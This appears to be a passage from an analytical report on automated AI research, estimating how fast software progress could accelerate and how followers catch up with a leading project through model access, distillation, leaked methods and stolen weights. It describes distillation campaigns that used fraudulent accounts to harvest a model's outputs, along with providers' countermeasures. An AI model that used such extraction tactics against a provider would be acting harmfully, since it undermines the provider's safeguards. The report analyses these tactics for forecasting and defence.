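Suppose that r is one, λ is 0.5, and a separate project takes 12 months for each generation. As before, each copy of the model from a fourfold run takes twice as much compute to run. Suppose also, generously, that each copy does as much research as four ordinary copies. A project that does one large run and keeps its other compute unchanged then has twice the research input for one generation. After that, if software and compute are interchangeable, an ordinary run with the improved software gives a model as good as the one from the large run, so the benefit of the large run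 ends.

| | Research input relative to one separate project | End of first generation | End of second | End of third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate project | 1 | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| Separate project after one pooled run | 2, then 1 | 8.5 months | 20.5 months | 32.5 months |
| Merged project, ordinary runs | 4 | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Merged project, one large run | 8, then 4 | 4.2 months | 10.2 months | 16.2 months |
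| Merged project, large runs every time | 8 | 4.2 months | 8.5 months | 12.7 months |

The pooled run puts a project three and a half months ahead of an outsider, and the lead is the same at the end of the third generation. A merged project with large runs is about eight months ahead of a separate project after one generation and 23 months ahead after three. Its software is 13 times as good after a year and 160 times as good after two.

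Most of this growing lead comes from pooling the research, which doubles the pace even with ordinary runs. The large runs multiply the pace by a further 1.4, but they would add nothing if each larger copy were worth only two ordinary ones.

A shortage of experiments would also reduce the contribution of larger models. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) treat research input as a combination of labour and experiment compute with equal weights, and set λ at 0.6. By their formula, quadrupling both makes progress 2.3 times as fast. Doubling the value of the labour by training larger models speeds up progress by only a further 23%, compared with 41% in the table.

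Other values of r change the dates but not the pattern. At an r of 0.7, the separate project finishes its third generation after 50 months and the merged project with large runs after 18. At an r of 1.9, they finish after 27 and 9.5 months. The lead in months is therefore longest when progress is slowing down, because the separate project then takes so long to make the same progress.

### How a head start could become a larger budget

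A single large run could also have lasting effects by bringing in money. A better model attracts customers and investors, who pay for more chips, and a project that keeps those chips has a lasting advantage. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop already operates within individual companies. However, they point out that developers pay for much of their compute with outside investment, so their budgets depend on investors' expectations as well as revenue.

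A few months' lead might have little effect. If it permanently raised a project's research input by 10%, then with λ at 0.5 the project would reach each later level about 5% sooner, a gain of less than two months over three years. The effect would be much larger if customers or investors strongly favoured the leading project.

The same loop may operate across the whole economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve each other's productivity, while rising output funds more research. In the model, growth accelerates without limit if these loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if the software loop alone would not. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. However,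 rising output could help every developer buy chips, so this loop also speeds up followers and does not by itself favour a merged project.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. The best data come from Stockfish, a chess program. Its developers estimate how much each update strengthens its play. Epoch AI converted these gains into equivalent amounts of extra computing time, and measured research by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value of one or slightly more is quite possible.

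For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years and the number of people publishing relevant papers. Each estimate is therefore based on a single data point for progress.

| Type of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (a common type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
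| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

The figure for image recognition, which Forethought considers more relevant to frontier AI than the others, ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. It measures the compute needed to train a model, while the figure for reinforcement learning measures the data needed. Neither is quite the right measure for the law, since the number of automated researchers depends on the compute needed to run them. Estimates for the whole US economy are about 0.25 to 0.32, so returns in software appear unusually high.

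Chan and colleagues take their central estimates, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who counted paper authors in three fields of AI research. The 90% intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7, and from 1.1 to 3.2, so only one of the three excludes values below one. Author counts can also mislead in either direction, because a narrow count leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas contributed and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing.

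A more serious problem is that compute grew quickly throughout the period. Some of the apparent returns to research may have come from larger experiments, or from methods that work well only in large models. Chan and colleagues conclude that r would be lower if compute stayed fixed or grew slowly.

Davidson and Houlden try to correct for this and several other problems. They start from the estimate for image recognition and adjust it step by step.

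| Consideration | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further improvements | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before research is fully automated | 1.2 |

The first adjustment is proportionally the largest. A developer whose training becomes twice as efficient can train a model with twice the effective compute, and they estimate that this is as useful as doubling the number of copies twice. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. The reduction from 3 to 1.7 comes from an OpenAI analysis that held performance fixed and found that training efficiency in image recognition doubled every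 16 months, rather than every nine months as in the original estimate.

They put r between 0.4 and 3.6 and call their analysis speculative. Their reduction of r by only a quarter for experiment compute is especially debatable. They keep it that small partly because the number of experiments near the frontier has not grown even though total compute has. But their own model gives experiments half the weight in research. If they had halved r at that step and kept the later adjustments in proportion, they would have ended at about 0.8. The answer again depends on whether important experiments have to grow with the largest runs.

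Cunningham and colleagues estimate an r of about one from more recent figures, since training efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. Their research inputs include experiment compute as well as people, so r would again be lower if compute were fixed.

Together, these estimates put r near one, with wide uncertainty in both directions. Tadepalli's requirement that both efficiency and capability improve fast enough is another reason not to rely on a single value. If r is close to one, a head start stays about the same in relative terms, and the case for a growing lead depends on whether the merged project keeps its larger budget.

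### How fast progress could accelerate

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen after full automation if r stayed at its estimated level. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software would then take 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency. Progress would be ten times as fast as today after eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months.

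This result is very sensitive to λ. With the same r but a λ of 0.5, each doubling takes 91% as long as the last, and reaching ten times today's pace takes about 44 months. Software would have to improve by a factor of about 15 million to get there, compared with about 360 in the original calculation. A developer may run out of possible improvements before then.

The calculation starts from today's pace, but automation might also cause a sudden jump. In the scenario used in Forethought's interviews, 30 fast copies replace each researcher. Davidson and Houlden estimate from surveys and simple models that this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They then simulated later progress with compute held fixed, and found about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than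 ten years would. They measure a year of progress at recent rates and attribute half of it to software, so three years of AI progress from software alone means six years of software progress.

An r below one would still allow fast progress for a while after such a jump. In Forethought's example, a project's software doubles in the first month after full automation. Even at an r of 0.7, when each doubling takes about a third longer than the last, it would improve about thirtyfold within a year.

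### Time spent on training

In the law, every software improvement helps the automated researchers immediately, but in reality many help only after another training run of perhaps three months. The old model can keep doing research during the run, but it doesn't benefit from what the new one is learning.

This delay reduces the leader's advantage. Suppose the separate project's 12-month generation consists of nine months of research followed by a three-month training run, with no research during the run. With eight times the research input, the merged project finishes the research in 3.2 months. If its larger run also takes three months, a generation takes 6.2 months, and the merged project is 1.9 times as fast instead of 2.8. If r is above one, research time keeps shrinking for both projects, until each needs little more than three months per generation. The merged project's lead in time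 would then stop growing.

The merged project could instead use its extra chips to finish an ordinary run sooner. If four times the chips cut the run to about three weeks, a generation would take 5.3 months, including 4.5 months of research with four times the input. This is faster than with the larger run, although the larger run gives a better researcher. Training steps must happen in order, so the run might not speed up that much, but even a six-week run would give a slightly shorter generation. The merged project would have less capable models to sell, but it would improve its software faster. When training takes up much of each generation, pooling compute may therefore help more by shortening runs than by enlarging them.

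More efficient training can also shorten runs. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which the length of a run has to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. To achieve this, the project uses one doubling of software to shorten training instead of making the model more capable. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings of software instead of about five. This changed the probabilities of rapid progress by no more than about two percentage points.

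Chan and colleagues mention another possible way around the delay, which is to improve the same model repeatedly through post-training. According to Forethought, single post-training innovations have often improved performance in particular areas as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as an increase of about a hundredfold. A project could therefore produce several generations of automated researchers without repeating the longest part of training.

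This would make a one-off large run more valuable, because each later version would be built on the same large model and keep some of its advantage. A three-and-a-half-month head start could then grow as long as post-training kept up with newly trained models. Davidson and Houlden warn that improvements to a fixed model may run out quickly, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far the approach can go.

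### Limits and temporary spurts

Software cannot improve forever on fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden guess that when AI systems first automate all AI research, training efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They assume that training such a system takes about 10^28 operations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in 30 years of learning. Matching human learning would be an improvement of about 4 orders of magnitude, or 2 to 6 given the uncertainty. They think a further 4 to 10 are possible, because people learn from little data, much of it irrelevant to their work, and because evolution was limited to slow biological parts. They call how far efficiency can improve a massive remaining uncertainty.

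In their model, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit and reaches zero there. At their median values, r starts at 1.2 and falls to 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. By then, the pace of progress has risen about 15% beyond the initial eightfold jump, and afterwards it falls. So at these values nearly all the speedup comes from the jump, which each separate project would also get once it had automated its research. The fast scenarios in their simulations come from higher values of r, more distant limits or a larger initial jump.

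A limit on how much algorithms can improve would eventually end the merged project's lead in software. The merged project would reach the limit first and its algorithms would stop improving, and the separate projects would catch up later. The merged project would then keep only whatever advantage comes from having more chips. If the limit is many orders of magnitude away, catching up may take so long that other events decide the competition first.

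Progress may also stall much earlier because AI systems are better at some kinds of improvement than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts". Suppose half of a project's compute goes into a process that AI systems can improve and half into one they can't. Making the first process ten times as efficient makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient, and improving that process further can never make the whole more than twice as efficient. Some kinds of improvement also have a low limit. If a chip spends half its time on useful calculations, better code can at most double its output.

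A merged project might move quickly through such a spurt and then stall at an obstacle while the separate projects caught up. Its lead would grow again only if it got past the obstacle sooner than they did. Cunningham's team expects AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new network designs.

### How strong the loop is now

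AI systems do not yet do all AI research, so the fully automated law does not describe the present. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether the loop is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. This requires the product of three quantities to be greater than one:

- Returns to research, which they put at about one.
- The percentage by which research productivity rises when models become slightly more capable.
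- The number of points that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, for each unit of the natural logarithm of software efficiency. They estimate this at 6.5.

The second quantity, how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity, is the least known. It has to be at least 15% for the product to exceed one. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

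They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is 9% for each of those points, compounded. At that rate, the product is a little under 0.6. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true product is probably lower. This fits Anthropic's judgement in August that its research was not yet twice as fast.

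But the 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI systems became much more useful. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last nine of the 16 points, the recent return would have been just above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

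Even crossing it might change less than it appears to. The calculation measures capability with a general index, but the loop depends only on the narrower ability to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think that ability is more likely to accelerate in the near term than ability across all useful tasks. A merged project could then pull ahead in training efficiency while its models improved much more slowly at the work customers pay for. That would limit the revenue available to keep its budget larger than everyone else's.

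## How quickly followers catch up

The merged project's lead grows from one generation to the next only if its rivals learn nothing from it. But they can buy access to its models, train on the models' outputs, copy its methods, hire its staff or steal the models. Each route gives them some of the benefit of the large run without its cost.

### The fast-follower argument

A leader might use each of its models to build the next one, then sell access to the third. A rival could buy access and use that model to build a fourth. Because the rival didn't pay for the research behind the first three, it could spend the savings on its own next training run, and might even overtake the leader. If so, automated research does not secure a lead, because rivals can buy access to the model that does the research.

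In the earlier three-generation example, an outside project with one unit of each kind of compute takes 12 months per generation, while the merged project does a large run for every generation and takes 4.2 months. Suppose the outsider can also match any model five months after the merged project starts selling it. The table shows when each project completes each generation, in months from the start.

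| Generation | Merged project | Outsider alone | Outsider that copies | Outsider that copies, if the merged project sells each model one generation late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 12 | 9.2 | 12 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 24 | 13.5 | 17.7 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 36 | 17.7 | 22 |

Copying reduces the merged project's lead at the third generation from 23 months to five. If the merged project sells each model only once it has the successor, the lead is about nine months. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows whether copying would still take five months if progress were much faster.

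In this example the outsider stays close but never overtakes. By the time it matches a model, the merged project has used that model for five months with four times as much compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader has a better chance. The argument therefore counts more against a lead from a head start or a single large run than against one from a lasting advantage in compute.

### What each route transfers

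| Route | What the follower gets | What the leader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Buying access | The model's work, at the leader's price | Refuse to serve rivals, limit volume, sell weaker models |
| Distillation | Training data that passes on some of the model's skills | Hide the model's reasoning, detect bulk collection, alter answers |
| Published methods | Techniques for its own training runs | Publish less |
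| Leaks and staff moves | Unpublished techniques, and knowledge of what failed | Pay staff more, share secrets with fewer people |
| Stolen weights | The finished model | Improve security |

Even companies with their own frontier models want access to a competitor's. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, engineers at Google DeepMind prefer Claude to Google's own tools, and several reportedly threatened to leave if they had to switch. But a buyer doesn't own the model, and the leader can cut off access.

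Methods can spread quickly even when a developer says little about them. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several companies released their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Knowing that something works may encourage others to try it. But a follower still has to work out which details matter and then complete a training run of perhaps three months, and the leader keeps making progress in the meantime.

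Some useful methods are public from the start. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, credits the published optimiser Muon with a saving of about a factor of two. Leaders can use such methods too, so publication doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. Researchers also move between leaders and followers in both directions, but early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for purchasing power. This makes it harder for a poorer rival to hire researchers away from the leaders.

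Theft transfers the most, but a stolen model still needs chips to run. Ord points out that theft saves little if running a model at scale costs far more than training it. If the outsider in the example stole the merged project's model, its automated researchers would be just as good, but with a quarter of the compute it would still do research only half as fast at a λ of 0.5. The leader would therefore lose the advantage of its larger training run but keep the advantage of having more compute. To build a successor, the thief would also need the leader's training code and data, or equivalents of its own.

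### Distillation in 2026

Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of distillation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and called it the core of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement. The agencies also say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and refine its own software. This fits the fast-follower argument more closely, because the leader's model did some of the rival's development work.

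The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Perhaps the list also covers models distilled for later versions of V3. China rejects the accusations, according to the Tom's Hardware article *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), which also mentions a claim that an American company, Thinking Machines, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data.

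Final training runs make up a small share of MiniMax's and Z.ai's R&D compute. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that the two companies still need compute for experiments even if they copy other developers, which makes it less likely that distillation is the core of their work.

Distillation does seem to save a good deal of compute. Epoch AI's tentative guess is that it narrows a tenfold gap several times over but does not close it. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs, with these results:

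| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small models distilled from R1 kept most of its ability in mathematics but much less of its ability in science, so a single test can make distillation look far more effective than it is. Distilling R1 used about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, so the amount of data is probably not the main limit. A follower still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons reliably across many situations.

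Leaders have several defences against distillation. Anthropic looks for suspicious traffic patterns, tries to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and verifies high-risk accounts more strictly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. The US agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. These defences don't stop companies from buying logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

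### How far behind followers are

Most measurements compare the best closed models with the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

| Measurement | Open models' lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
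| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |

The four-month figure favors open models. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model must instead have the higher central score, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

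*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the 20-hour attack. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The results suggest that the lag has shrunk from 6 to 10 months in 2025, but AISI warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more recent estimate of 6 to 7 months, but this estimate uses a different index, so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

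The true lag in general ability may be longer than public benchmarks show. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers can tune models to public tests, and open-weight developers may do so more than closed ones. A four-month lag on public benchmarks could therefore mean a true lag of seven or eight months.

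The difference in compute could explain a lag of that size even if the followers' methods were as good as the leaders'. The companies behind open models typically have about a tenth of the leaders' compute, and on the capability trends described earlier, a tenfold difference in training compute corresponds to 6.5 to 8 months of progress. This suggests that knowledge spreads well but doesn't make up for having less compute. By the same reasoning, an outsider that kept up with the merged project's methods might trail it by four or five months.

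Kimi K3 is an example of uneven catching up. The US agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models available in June. In July, AISI expected K3's weights at the end of that month. If both are right, Moonshot used a new frontier model's outputs within weeks. Yet in a joint British and American evaluation, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 was far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks. Distillation may be the reason, because Fable 5's answers may have contained little for K3 to learn from on these tasks. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that safeguards greatly reduce its strongest models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks.

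### The falling cost of a fixed capability

A follower can also wait until a given level of capability takes less compute to reach. If algorithmic progress continues at the earlier estimates of threefold to tenfold a year, a model that now requires the merged project's run, with four times the compute of an ordinary run, will require only an ordinary run in 7 to 15 months, even if no project gets more compute. These rates describe the whole field, so a leader that kept its methods secret could slow progress for everyone else.

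In individual cases, followers can appear to catch up much faster. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 on the capabilities index in February 2025, with an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 operations of training compute. Three months later, an updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 with an eighth of that compute. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it in January 2026 with about an eleventh of the compute. Better algorithms cannot plausibly explain an eightfold saving in three months, so the earlier model must have been less efficient for its time, or the later one benefited from distillation or tuning to the tests. The compute estimates for closed models are also uncertain, and none of the figures include the compute that went into a teacher model.

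The cost of running a fixed capability falls too. Open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. AISI compared GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks that both always solved, and found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at advertised prices and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A follower may therefore be able to run more copies for the same money, although prices include profit margins and may not reflect the compute used.

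### A short lag can be a large gap

The same lag in time is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. In the three-generation example, a five-month lag means the leader's software is 1.8 times as good as the follower's at the outsider's pace of progress, and 5.1 times as good at the merged project's pace.

Published lags also measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's present level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the present frontier. The two can differ greatly if the leader progresses faster. After one year, an outsider that copies nothing has completed its first generation, which the merged project completed about eight months earlier, but the outsider will need another 22 months to reach the merged project's current level.

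A follower can be only a few months behind and still score substantially lower than the leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 reached 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 did. Claude Fable 5 was then at 60.

### When smaller models match larger ones

Developers' smaller models often catch up with their larger ones within months. The table pairs models from three companies' larger and smaller product lines and compares them on Epoch AI's index.

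| Larger model | Score | Later, smaller model | Score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 156.3 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 152.6 | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | GPT-5.4 mini | 148.7 | 7 months |

The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so each pair is close to a tie. The companies don't disclose the models' sizes, and the smaller ones could also have taken a lot of compute to train if they were heavily overtrained.

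The smaller models in these results may owe much of their quality to larger ones, since frontier developers routinely distill their own models. If so, the large run is still essential as a source of training data, and it would be even more valuable to the merged project, which could distill its larger model into copies that cost less to run. If new methods made the smaller models better instead, a separate project could achieve the same quality without a large run of its own. Developers could settle this by training a small model with and without a larger one's outputs and publishing the comparison.

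Distilled models may also be weaker than their scores suggest. Epoch AI notes that people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Nobody has shown whether distillation preserves research taste.

### Keeping the best model internal

The simplest reply to the fast-follower argument is that a leader does not have to sell its best model. It can use that model for its own research and sell an older, weaker or narrower one, or finished products that the best model helped to make. It can also limit how much each customer uses. Leaders already withhold some models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, which is partly why Epoch AI thinks its lag estimate may be too low. Ord expects outsiders to see even less of the best systems if developers use more inference compute during training.

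A leader could also sell its best model but train it to refuse to help with AI research. This would probably be harder than blocking cyberattacks, because speeding up a training run looks much like the ordinary software engineering that customers pay for.

A project that holds a model back loses revenue it could have spent on its next run. Suppose selling each model one generation late cuts the merged project's research input by 30%. With λ at 0.5, each generation then takes 5.1 months instead of 4.2, and the project finishes the third generation two and a half months later. Its lead over the copying outsider is still about ten months at that point, compared with five if it sells every model immediately. Withholding models is therefore worthwhile if copying is the main threat, but it slows the project's own progress.

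A leader that waits four months to sell a model could lose a lot of revenue. If open models match it within four to seven months, the delay takes up much of the period in which the leader could charge a premium. Open models are also becoming more serious competitors. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

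However, a leader that serves fewer customers has more chips for research. At most a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Moving all of that to R&D would have increased R&D compute by about half, which would have sped up research by a little over a fifth at a λ of 0.5. But without sales, the company would depend on investors to keep paying for the chips.

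A leader with no close rival loses the least by keeping its best model internal. If four separate projects have similar models and one withholds its best, it loses customers to the other three, and followers can distill from the other three's models instead. A merged project would not have this problem unless an outsider came close, so a merger could slow the spread of frontier capabilities as well as speed up research. It would also put all four projects' secrets in one organization, where a single theft could expose them all.
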